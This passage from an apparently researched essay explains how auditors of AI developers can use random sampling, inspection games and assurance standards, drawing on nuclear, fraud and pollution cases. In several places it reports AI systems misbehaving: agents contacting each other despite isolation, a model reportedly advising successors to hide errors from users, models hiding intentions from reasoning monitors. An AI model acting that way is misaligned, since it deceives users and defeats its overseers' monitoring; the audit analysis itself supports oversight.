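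A caught 15 of B's 20, or 75%, which suggests a total of 24 / 0.75, or 32. In general, if the reviewers find a and b defects and have m in common, the estimated total is

a × b / m

and the estimated number that both missed is

(a − m)(b − m) / m

Here that is 9 × 5 / 15, or three.

The estimate is sensitive to how many defects the reviewers found in common. If they had only 12 in common, the estimate would rise to eight missed defects, and if they had 18, it would fall to fewer than one. The reviewers must also agree on when two findings are the same defect.

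As with the lists, the estimate depends on the two reviewers' misses being unrelated. Suppose there are ten more defects that neither reviewer could recognise, because both learned from the same manual. A still finds 24, B still finds 20, and the overlap is still 15, so the estimate stays at 32 although the true number is now 42. If one reviewer concentrates on scoring code and the other on test questions, they will have few finds in common, and the formula will instead overestimate how many defects they missed.

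Reviewers are more likely to miss the same defects than to divide the work perfectly, so auditors should usually treat the result as a minimum. The assumption is more reasonable when the reviewers have different training and methods.

A related calculation uses the number of defect types found only once. Suppose the 29 defects, found in randomly drawn records, are of 12 types, six of which appear only once. By a standard estimate, the chance that the next defect is of a new type is about 6/29, or 21%. If every type had appeared several times, new types would probably be rare. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) addresses a similar problem with language models. It repeatedly prompts each model to name theorems and uses the answers to estimate how many more the model could name. Including this estimate changes how the models rank. Like the calculation with two reviewers, this one can't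 count anything that the search method would never find.

### What random samples find cheaply

Defenders of random sampling can object that most of these misses come from how each item is examined, not from which items are chosen. If nobody thinks to ask whether the test machines are online, reading all 141,006 transcripts is little better than reading 3,000. A risk-directed auditor who trusts the same scoring program gets the same wrong scores.

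This is a fair defence of random selection, but it doesn't justify spending the whole audit that way. Suppose an auditor has 120 hours and each release file takes an hour to read. Reading 59 randomly chosen files gives at least a 95% chance of finding a visible fault that affects 5% or more of releases. Reading another 61 would lower that threshold only to about 2.5%. The auditor might instead spend those 61 hours on tests of the shared scoring program, two or three complete traces and a second reviewer for some of the files.

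Small samples are among the best ways to find widespread faults that a reader can recognise in a single item. Reviewers able to see the errors in the original FrontierMath would almost certainly have discovered that they were widespread by checking ten problems, and a check of 100 reward inputs would very probably have revealed Anthropic's training error. Wijk and colleagues checked their own evidence by drawing a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

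Random reading can also reveal faults that nobody has thought of, which targeted tests don't look for. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, a person reading 100 random transcripts would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 1,200 that were in contact. With 90,000 agents, the chance would still have been 74%. Many of those agents wrote openly in their reasoning about having found others, and some expressed delight. A reader who knew the agents were supposed to be working alone could have noticed this without setting out to test isolation.

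## When the audited company can anticipate or conceal

Sampling formulas assume that a defect stays in place for an auditor to find. But managers who want to hide a violation can break a rule in months when no visit is due, tidy the files they expect the auditor to request, leave a project off the register, or make staff afraid to talk. How well sampling works against them depends on what they know in advance and which records they control.

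### When a violation pays

Game theorists, who study decisions that depend on what other people will do, call this situation an inspection game. In its simplest form, a company gains g from a violation, such as launching a model without a required test. If an auditor catches the violation, the company loses L in fines, customers and delays. With a detection chance of d, the violation pays on average unless

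d × L > g

The chance of detecting a violation is the chance that the auditor examines the right item, multiplied by q, the probability that they recognise the violation when they examine it. Suppose an early launch is worth $2 million, getting caught costs $20 million, and the auditor recognises half the violations they examine. The auditor must then examine more than 20% of launches to make violations unprofitable.

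If a company would lose less from being caught than it would gain from the violation, even certain detection won't deter it. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so a company that cared only about the fine would still launch early for a gain of $2 million. Lost customers, lawsuits or criticism would have to provide the rest of the deterrent. The person who decides may also have different incentives from the company, for example if a manager earns a bonus for launching on time and the company pays the fine.

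The auditor also chooses how often to visit. Say a visit costs $100,000 and catching a violation is worth $2 million to the public. If the auditor always visits, the company complies and the visits find nothing. If the auditor then stops visiting, breaking the rule becomes profitable again. In the only stable outcome, the auditor visits 20% of launches and the company breaks the rule on 10% of launches, just often enough for the average visit to be worth its cost.

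The auditor can do better by committing to a rate beforehand. If a law or contract fixes the rate at 25% and a random draw picks the launches, the company expects to gain $2 million and lose $2.5 million from each violation, so it complies every time. The company can know the rate, as long as it doesn't know which launches will be drawn.

### The months after a visit

Under a fixed rotation, the company knows when each function will be audited. If auditors visit incident response every January, its managers know in February that they have 11 months until the next visit. They can understaff it all summer and restore full staffing by December.

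The table compares three ways of allocating three deep audits a quarter at a company with 12 functions. For each, it gives the chance that auditors visit a function in the quarter after its last audit. It also gives the loss needed to deter a violation confined to that quarter, assuming auditors recognise half of the violations they see.

| Selection | Chance of a visit in the next quarter | Loss needed to deter |
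|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly rotation | 0% | No loss is large enough |
| Two by rotation, one at random | 10% | 20 times the gain |
| All three at random | 25% | 8 times the gain |

Drawing all three at random deters best in that quarter, but leaves about a third of functions unvisited each year. The mixed programme gives up some deterrence to ensure that auditors eventually reach every function. Rotation works better than the table implies when a violation leaves records that nobody can alter, because next January's auditors can still find it.

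Random selection doesn't make a visit a surprise if the auditor gives two weeks' notice, and an unannounced visit is still predictable if the auditor only ever asks for the flagship model. To keep staff from preparing particular files, the auditor should draw the sample after the company has committed itself to a list. Election officials in Colorado finalize their ballot records before rolling dice in public to start the random draw. An AI auditor could ask the developer for a digital fingerprint of its complete list of logs and draw the sample an hour later. If someone changed the list after that, the fingerprint would no longer match, but it can't show that the original list was complete.

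In a surprise audit, the people who understand a system may be away, and nobody will have gathered the documents. Surprise therefore suits short checks of existing records better than deep audits, which take weeks of interviews.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that governments have not diverted nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and they plan for an opponent who knows their methods. For plutonium, the agency sets a "significant quantity" at 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

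Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. A diverter could empty four of them, take half from eight, or take a tenth from 40. In general, someone who needs an amount M, and takes a share f from containers that each hold x, has to falsify

r = M / (f × x)

containers. For a 95% chance of checking at least one of them, the inspector needs a random sample of about

n = (N − (r − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/r))

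where N is the number of containers in the store.

| Removed from each container | Containers falsified | Random checks needed | What each check must be able to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 | 105 | An empty container |
| Half | 8 | 62 | A shortfall of half |
| A tenth | 40 | 13 | A shortfall of a tenth |

The diverter can take a little plutonium from each of many containers, which makes the inspector more likely to sample a falsified container but less likely to recognise it. The inspector doesn't know which method the diverter will choose, so the inspection plan has to cover them all. The inspector could check 105 containers with a quick instrument that shows whether any plutonium is present, measure 62 of those more carefully, and send samples from 13 to a laboratory.

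A diverter who knew this plan could take four fifths of the plutonium from each of five containers, leaving enough in each to pass the quick measurement. The 62 careful measurements would then have only an 85% chance of including at least one of the five. The inspector would need 90 careful measurements to raise that chance to 95%.

The approach differs from the zero-defect rule in how it sets the tolerable rate. The inspector starts with the smallest theft that matters and calculates the fewest items a thief would have to falsify to conceal it. An AI auditor could sometimes do the same, though this is an inference. Suppose a model succeeded in 600 of 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task, and company policy requires extra safeguards at 50%. To report a score below 50%, someone would have to relabel at least 101 successes as failures. An auditor who reads 28 random transcripts and checks their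 labels has a 95% chance of finding at least one relabeled success.

The company might instead shorten the time allowed for every attempt until the success rate really falls below 50%. All 1,000 labels would then be correct, and the auditor could find the change only by checking the settings or rerunning attempts. The hardest case is when the company has only one thing to hide, such as a single training run, because r is 1 and the auditor has to examine 95% of the list.

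### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while passing audits of its quality system. Around 300,000 women received PIP implants. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

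TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland announced every visit and never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

More announced visits would probably not have helped, because staff could show the auditors approved materials each time. An auditor might have caught the fraud by cutting open implants bought from a hospital, or by comparing the company's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold. EU rules now require certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. With one visit every five years, an auditor has only about a 20% chance of visiting during a violation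 that lasts 12 months, so the product tests may matter more than the unannounced visits.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recommend the German TÜV inspection bodies, which include TÜV Rheinland, as a model for AI. The PIP case suggests that a long-established outside inspector can still fail if the company knows when the inspector will come and what will be inspected.

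### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Few researchers have measured how audits change the behaviour of people who might cheat, partly because cheating is hard to measure. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured it by digging into roads in Java, in a study of 608 villages that had each received money to surface a road. In the villages chosen for the audit treatment, Olken announced before construction began that government auditors would certainly examine the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

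After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from each to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated real cost with what each village claimed to have spent. On average, 24% of the money was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

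Even so, villages that were certain to be audited still could not account for nearly 20% of their spending. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural. Half of the villages had kept expense ledgers improperly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Such findings are suspicious but don't prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. In terms of the inspection game, an audit was almost certain, but detection and punishment were much less likely. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

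The audits may also have moved some of the corruption elsewhere. The auditors didn't check who worked on the road, and relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work in audited villages than in other villages. Olken found some signs of favouritism, such as relatives' greater chance of getting better-paid work, though officials may have hired them because they trusted them to work well. An AI company that knows which evaluations the auditor will rerun could likewise take shortcuts in the others.

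The experiment is good evidence that a higher chance of an audit reduces cheating, but the villages had months of warning, so it doesn't show that surprise reduces cheating.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

An auditor can also help a company to conceal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator, covering 473 plants. Half kept the existing system. The other half got a package of four changes:

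- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements;
- a separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many reported values were just below the limit. Some auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost, so they probably didn't take them all. The new package cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, made the largest cuts.

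Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each of these auditors' reports across the two groups. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the new terms rather than from more honest auditors. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant and threatened to decertify those who cheated. Because all four changes came together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed, although Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

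The Illinois Act is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the payment may not depend on the result. Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer.

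Koivula and Tlaie propose an arrangement much like Gujarat's central fund. AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent non-profit would use the money to select and pay assessors. They don't propose repeat checks of the assessors' work, which the Gujarat package included. If an auditor had falsified five of 40 findings and a second team rechecked eight of the 40 at random, the team would have a 69% chance of rechecking at least one falsified finding.

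### How frauds come to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people who defrauded their own employers. The association's members investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit exposed 15%, management review 13% and external audit about 2%, although 83% of the organisations had external audits of their accounts.

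The figure for external auditors is low partly because they look for errors large enough to distort a company's accounts, and the median fraud cost $104,000. The frauds they did find were much larger, with a median loss of $375,000. The cases also exclude any fraud that nobody discovered and any fraud that people decided against because they expected an audit.

Still, the figures suggest why examining documents is a weak defence against deceit. Only 11% of the fraudsters did not try to conceal their fraud. In 39% of cases they created false paper documents, and in 28% false electronic ones. An auditor who sampled those files might have found nothing wrong, while a colleague who saw the work being done could have known they were false.

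Organisations that used surprise audits had a median fraud loss of $74,000 and discovered frauds in eight months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for the others. These organisations may also be better run in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that the audits alone caused the difference.

### Who picks the sample and supplies the records

An auditor of an AI developer can remove much of the company's opportunity to arrange the evidence by personally drawing the random sample from a list the company has already committed to. This takes little effort. Getting records the company doesn't control is harder, because Olken's engineers could dig up the road, while an AI auditor mostly reads logs generated by the company's own software.

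Outside the company, cloud providers keep bills for computing power, test contractors keep logs, and customers keep the answers they received. An auditor could also buy access under an ordinary customer's name and compare the model's answers with those of the version supplied for testing. Volkswagen passed emissions tests for years with software that recognised when a car was in the laboratory, until researchers measured the exhaust on the road. An auditor who only uses an account the company set up for evaluation could be deceived in the same way.

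### What a refusal should imply

A developer may refuse to show an item for good reasons, such as a customer's privacy or the risk of theft. But if the auditor leaves out refused items, a dishonest developer can hide the bad ones by refusing to show them. Auditors could prevent this by counting refused items as deviations, as financial auditors do with items they can't check.

An auditor might draw 59 transcripts, of which the company withholds two and the other 57 are clean. Dropping the two gives an upper limit of about 5% on the defect rate, with 95% confidence, while counting them as defects raises the limit to about 10%. The company can avoid having them automatically counted as defects by offering another way to check them, such as letting the auditor read them on site or having a second, cleared auditor read them.

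Economists have a theoretical argument for judging refusals even more harshly. If companies lose nothing by showing a good record, every company with one will show it, so readers can assume that a hidden record is bad. The argument weakens when disclosure would harm the company, for example by revealing trade secrets. It is therefore reasonable to count a refused item as a defect when calculating what the sample supports, but not to accuse the company of a violation.

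When access ends, the auditor should stop applying earlier conclusions to later activity. After Iran removed IAEA cameras in 2022, the agency did not treat the lack of new evidence as reassuring and reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access.

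### Whether staff may speak freely

A few employees willing to talk can reveal more than a large sample of files. Suppose ten employees know that managers approved a release despite alarming results, and each has a 10% chance of telling an auditor. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. An auditor who reads 59 of 300 release files at random has only a 20% chance of drawing the file for that release. But if fear lowers each employee's chance of telling to 2%, the chance of a tip falls to 18%. These calculations assume that the employees decide independently, but one frightening event can silence all ten.

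On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the outside investigators. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

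All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says that the access dated from earlier work, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

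OpenAI says that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. In its full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and repeats its commitment to outside assessors. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, that using it was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. METR declined to comment.

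OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its findings, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. Wang, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, fears that staff will be too frightened "to tell the auditors what's really going on". Neither is a neutral witness. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR.

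Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. That would help honest employees whichever account is true. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the models' basic designs). This policy is clearer than leaving employees to guess, but the danger may lie in an excluded category. The dismissed researchers were concerned that new architectures could make models harder to monitor.

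Who controls the reporting channel also matters. Olken also gave villagers anonymous comment forms, which reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out, so that village officials couldn't steer them to their supporters. An evaluator could similarly run its own reporting channel rather than rely on the company's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a measure under discussion in which company employees would watch embedded teams as they work. This might prevent theft of secrets, but it would also discourage reporting, since few people would report their manager in front of a colleague.

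### Negligence or deceit?

Many auditors would object that planning for dishonesty addresses the wrong problem, because the known failures at AI developers and their evaluators mostly look like mistakes. Irregular's customers did not know that test machines were online, Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to the reward program through a technical error, and METR found the fault in its own calculation. People don't time their mistakes to avoid an audit, so an ordinary random sample should detect them with the probability that the formulas give.

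Treating staff as suspects can also deprive auditors of the exception logs they depend on, because engineers who expect punishment for every lapse may stop recording small ones. Tamper-evident systems and several independent teams cost millions of dollars a year, money that could instead pay for more tests of shared tools.

However, the list of known failures is biased towards mistakes, because companies disclosed many of the failures voluntarily and successful deceit stays hidden. Olken's auditors mostly found poor paperwork in villages where nearly a fifth of the money was missing. They could not have determined from the records alone whether the cause was carelessness or theft.

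Whichever view is right, it makes sense for auditors to draw the sample themselves, at random, because this costs hardly more than accepting the company's selection and helps against both kinds of failure. The expensive measures are harder to justify without knowing how common deceit is, and auditors could collect evidence on that in several ways.

Auditors can test for concealment by choosing at random which visits to announce. If failures are honest mistakes, they should find about as many defects on announced visits as on surprise ones. If staff are cleaning up beforehand, they will find fewer on announced visits. If defects turned up on 10% of announced visits and 30% of surprise ones, auditors would need about 60 visits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so they would have to pool results from several companies. Innocent tidying before a visit would also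 produce a gap, so auditors should check whether staff corrected the files openly or altered the files' history.

Auditors could also let a company choose one set of transcripts, then draw a second set themselves at random from the same logs. If the company's set had far fewer problems, that would show that its selections can't be trusted to represent the rest, even if staff had only picked their best work.

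An auditor can also learn from the direction of errors. Honest mistakes in recorded scores should sometimes make a model look safer and sometimes more dangerous. If the two were equally likely, the chance that at least 17 of 20 errors favoured the company would be about 0.13%. Scores bunched just below the level at which a company must act would be another warning sign, as they were in Gujarat. But staff may recheck bad results more carefully than good ones, correcting mistakes that hurt the company and overlooking those that helped it. The remaining errors would then tend to favour the company even if nobody had lied.

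## From sample results to a stated conclusion

Suppose an auditor draws 59 safety exceptions at random from last year's register and finds that managers approved all of them. The auditor can tell outsiders, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the exceptions on that register lacked approval. This statement is accurate because it is limited to a stated rate, period and list. Saying that managers approve all safety exceptions would claim more than the sample supports.

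### What a sample can do for each type of claim

How much a clean sample supports depends on the type of claim.

| Type | Example | What a random sample can do | What the auditor may write if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | "Fewer than 5% of exceptions lacked approval" | Set an upper limit on the rate | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of the exceptions on the register lacked approval" |
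| Universal negative | "No model ever reached the internet during a test" | Disprove the claim with one case, but not prove it | "We found no case in 3,000 random runs. With 95% confidence, it happened in fewer than 0.1% of runs" |
| Completeness | "We disclosed all our training runs" | Nothing, if the auditor draws from the company's own list | "We drew 59 runs from the cloud provider's bills and found them all on the company's list" |
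| Adequacy | "Our tests are strong enough to reveal dangerous abilities" | Supply facts for a judgement | "In our judgement the tests are strong enough, by the criteria below" |

A conclusion that a company's records are complete depends on the quality of the separate source used to check them. For example, if the company also ran models on its own computers, a cloud provider's bills would not include those runs.

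Company announcements often combine several types of claim. "We tested every model for dangerous capabilities before release" is a universal negative (no model was released untested) that also assumes the list of models is complete and the tests are adequate. An auditor can give a separate conclusion on each part. A single verdict would let readers mistake strong evidence that the tests took place for evidence that they were adequate.

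### Apollo's four claims about OpenAI

Apollo Research is one of the four outside evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. It studies whether AI models scheme, meaning they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It focuses on subversion, where a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether evaluations can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

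Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had worded the same four points as claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
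- someone would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The claim about training is that it never rewards subversion. Apollo could read a random sample of training episodes and put an upper limit on the share in which the model earned a reward for subversion. But training might reward an act that the model has not yet tried. To look for such rewards, an auditor could draw training environments at random, insert a subversive act into each, and check whether the reward rises. If it did not rise in any of 59 environments, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the environments reward that kind of act. Even a share below 5% might be too high if a model can learn subversion from a few environments.

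The conclusion would also cover only the training Apollo was allowed to examine. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complains that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that part contained a fifth of the environments, and 59 environments drawn from it were all clean, as many as 81% of all environments could still have rewarded subversion.

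A single case can disprove a claim that something never happened, but the auditor should check exactly which claim it disproves. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised later versions to hide errors from users. This would disprove a claim that the model never tried to influence its successors, but it would not by itself prove that training rewarded the attempt.

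What a claim about evaluations covers depends on its wording. In one version, which thezvi quotes, apparently from OpenAI's own announcement, strong evaluations and red-teaming "do not elicit subversion". An auditor can rerun a sample of the tests to put an upper bound on how often the model fails them. Apollo's October wording goes further by treating the results as evidence of how the model tends to behave outside the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and describes evaluations as proxies.

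OpenAI also reports a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them would misbehave. The sample can't establish whether the evaluations were "strong", because that is a question of adequacy.

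"Never attempted during internal use" is the hardest of the four to support. If staff and automated systems had run ten million internal sessions, and Apollo found no attempt in 3,000 drawn at random, nearly 10,000 sessions could still contain one. To rule out as few as ten such sessions, Apollo would have to read about 2.6 million. Apollo could truthfully write that it found no attempt in the sessions it examined, and give the upper limit that sample supports. It could not write "never", especially since UA.News reports that its access covers only agreed models and periods.

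A random sample of ordinary logs can't show that someone would detect subversive reasoning, because the logs may contain none. Apollo would have to plant examples. If OpenAI's monitors flagged all of 59 planted examples, Apollo could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. But a model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning would give the monitors nothing to flag, and testing with planted examples can't show how often that happens. Apollo's October claim is that someone would detect the reasoning, while its November question is only whether the reasoning would be "detectable". Reasoning that OpenAI's monitors never flagged might still be detectable by a person reading closely.

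The other findings depend on this one. If reviewers recognise only half of all attempts, then even with 3,000 clean sessions, nearly 20,000 sessions could contain an attempt, instead of 10,000. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three areas. If the training report comes out first, its readers won't yet know how much subversion Apollo could have overlooked.

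### When the sample contains a defect

The zero-defect plan supports its conclusion only if the sample contains no defects. An auditor who wants to allow for a defect needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion. For a tolerable rate of 5% at 95% confidence, allowing for one defect raises the required sample from 59 items to 93.

| Defects found | Sample needed to support "fewer than 5%" | Upper limit if the sample was 59 |
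|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 93 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 124 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 153 | 12.6% |

An auditor who planned for 59 items and finds one defect can always report the limit of 7.8%. Drawing another 34 items and claiming the 5% limit if they are all clean would give the company a second chance to pass. If the true defect rate is 5%, a sample of 59 is clean 4.8% of the time. The auditor finds exactly one defect and then 34 clean items another 2.6% of the time. The total risk of wrongly accepting the claim is therefore 7.5%, instead of the promised 5%.

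Each further extension raises the risk of accepting a company with a 5% defect rate. The risk is 10.6% if the auditor is willing to extend the sample to 124 items after two defects and to 153 after three. In principle, an auditor who could keep extending the sample forever would eventually accept the company.

The auditor can avoid this by planning the extension in advance. For example, the auditor might draw 70 items and accept the claim if all are clean. If there is exactly one defect, the auditor would draw another 30 and accept only if those are all clean. The total risk is then 4.9%. This plan is also fairer to a careful company. If only 1% of its exceptions lack approval, the company would pass the simple plan of 59 items 55% of the time and the two-step plan 75% of the time. The auditor would read about 80 files on average under the two-step plan.

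ISA 530, the international sampling standard that the Irish regulator has adopted, lists a larger sample among the possible responses to a bad result, but gives no formula for the extra risk. It has stricter rules for treating a defect as an anomaly, meaning that it does not represent the population. An auditor may do this only in "extremely rare circumstances", and must then do additional work and obtain a high degree of certainty that the defect does not affect the remaining items.

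Suppose a manager says that a new employee skipped an approval on their first day. Even if this is true, the case may not be an anomaly, because other new employees may have done the same. The auditor would need to check the exceptions that other new employees handled. If auditors could drop a defect whenever someone gave a plausible explanation, almost any sample would end up clean.

ISA 530 also requires auditors to investigate the cause of every defect. If several defects share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may decide to examine every item with that feature.

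When a defect has a shared cause, tracing that cause is better than projecting from the sample. Suppose an auditor reads 59 of 10,000 evaluation runs and finds one in which the model broke into an outside website. Simple projection gives about 170 such runs. But if the cause was an internet connection that should have been closed, all 10,000 runs may have had it, and the number of break-ins is a poor measure of how many runs were unsafe. The auditor should find out which machines had the connection and which runs used them.

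Few testing contracts provide for that kind of tracing, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media. It proposes that customers be able to ask, months later, whether their runs used a setup that turned out to be faulty. Evaluators could answer only if they had recorded the version and configuration used for each run.

### Limited, reasonable, qualified and disclaimed conclusions

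Accountants have standard forms for reporting results like these. An auditor could assess a claim about AI safety practices under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial accounts. The wording below adapts the standard's forms to a claim that managers approved safety exceptions.

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
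| Limited assurance | The auditor did less work and found no sign of a material error | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially wrong" |
| Reasonable assurance | The auditor has enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | "In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects" |
| Qualified | An error, or a gap in the evidence, is material but confined to part of the subject | "Except for the research division, whose records we could not examine, the claim is correct in all material respects" |
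| Disclaimed | The missing evidence could matter so widely that no conclusion is possible | "We do not express a conclusion" |

With either limited or reasonable assurance, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion, which is one that includes a reservation. If the evidence shows that a claim is wrong in ways that affect the whole subject, the auditor gives an adverse conclusion.

ISAE 3000 does not specify a confidence level or defect rate for any of these forms. One auditor could give reasonable assurance after sampling 25 items, and another after sampling 250. An auditor who used random sampling can tell readers much more by adding the defect rate, confidence level and sample size to the standard wording.

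Apollo does not work under ISAE 3000, but the dispute over its access at OpenAI would count as a scope limitation under that standard. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definitive result. Apollo could give a conclusion about the part of training it examined and state clearly how small that part was. If the claim concerned the model's whole training, Apollo would probably have to disclaim a conclusion.

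If an accountant knows beforehand that a client's terms would force them to disclaim a conclusion, ISAE 3000 also prohibits them from accepting the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. According to EconoTimes, Apollo said before starting that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. An accountant in that position might have had to refuse the work or call it something other than assurance, as Apollo does by calling it a pilot.

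### A model conclusion and a misleading one

The following conclusion is about an invented developer, Larkfield, which says that managers give written approval before a release for every decision to waive, shorten or postpone a safety test.

> *Qualified conclusion.* We tested Larkfield's statement for 2027. Before drawing the sample, we set a tolerable rate of 5% and planned to accept at most one defect. Larkfield recorded 1,240 exceptions on its main register in 2027 and 85 on a register kept by its research division. The company gave us a fixed copy of the main register on January 10, 2028, and we drew 93 entries from it with a random-number generator. To look for missing entries, we also drew 59 unfinished tests at random from the evaluation harness's logs, and the main register had an exception for each of them. One of our staff read the file for each sampled exception. Managers had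 approved 92 before release and one two days afterwards, so the statement is not true of every exception. The release system does not block a release that lacks an approval, so the same lapse could happen again. With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of the 1,240 exceptions on the main register lacked approval before release, assuming that we recognised every late or missing approval in the files we read. Larkfield did not let us examine the research division's register, and we give no conclusion on its 85 exceptions. We did not visit the two contractors that run tests for Larkfield or judge whether managers were right to approve the exceptions. This conclusion covers 2027 only. Readers should not apply it to later exceptions once Larkfield changes its release system or approval rules, or after January 31, 2029, whichever comes first.

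Larkfield could summarise the same audit in its publicity like this:

> Independent auditors examined Larkfield's safety exceptions and found, with 95% confidence, that its approval process works. About 99% of exceptions were approved in time.

The 99% is the share of the 93 sampled exceptions that had timely approval, but the summary presents it as the share of all exceptions. The audit does not rule out that as many as 61 exceptions on the main register lacked timely approval. If the 85 exceptions that the auditors could not see also lacked it, the total would be 146 of the 1,325, or 11%. The summary gives the confidence level without the 5% rate. Saying that the system "works" is a claim that it is adequate, although it let a release go out unapproved. The summary also omits the qualification, the year and the research division.

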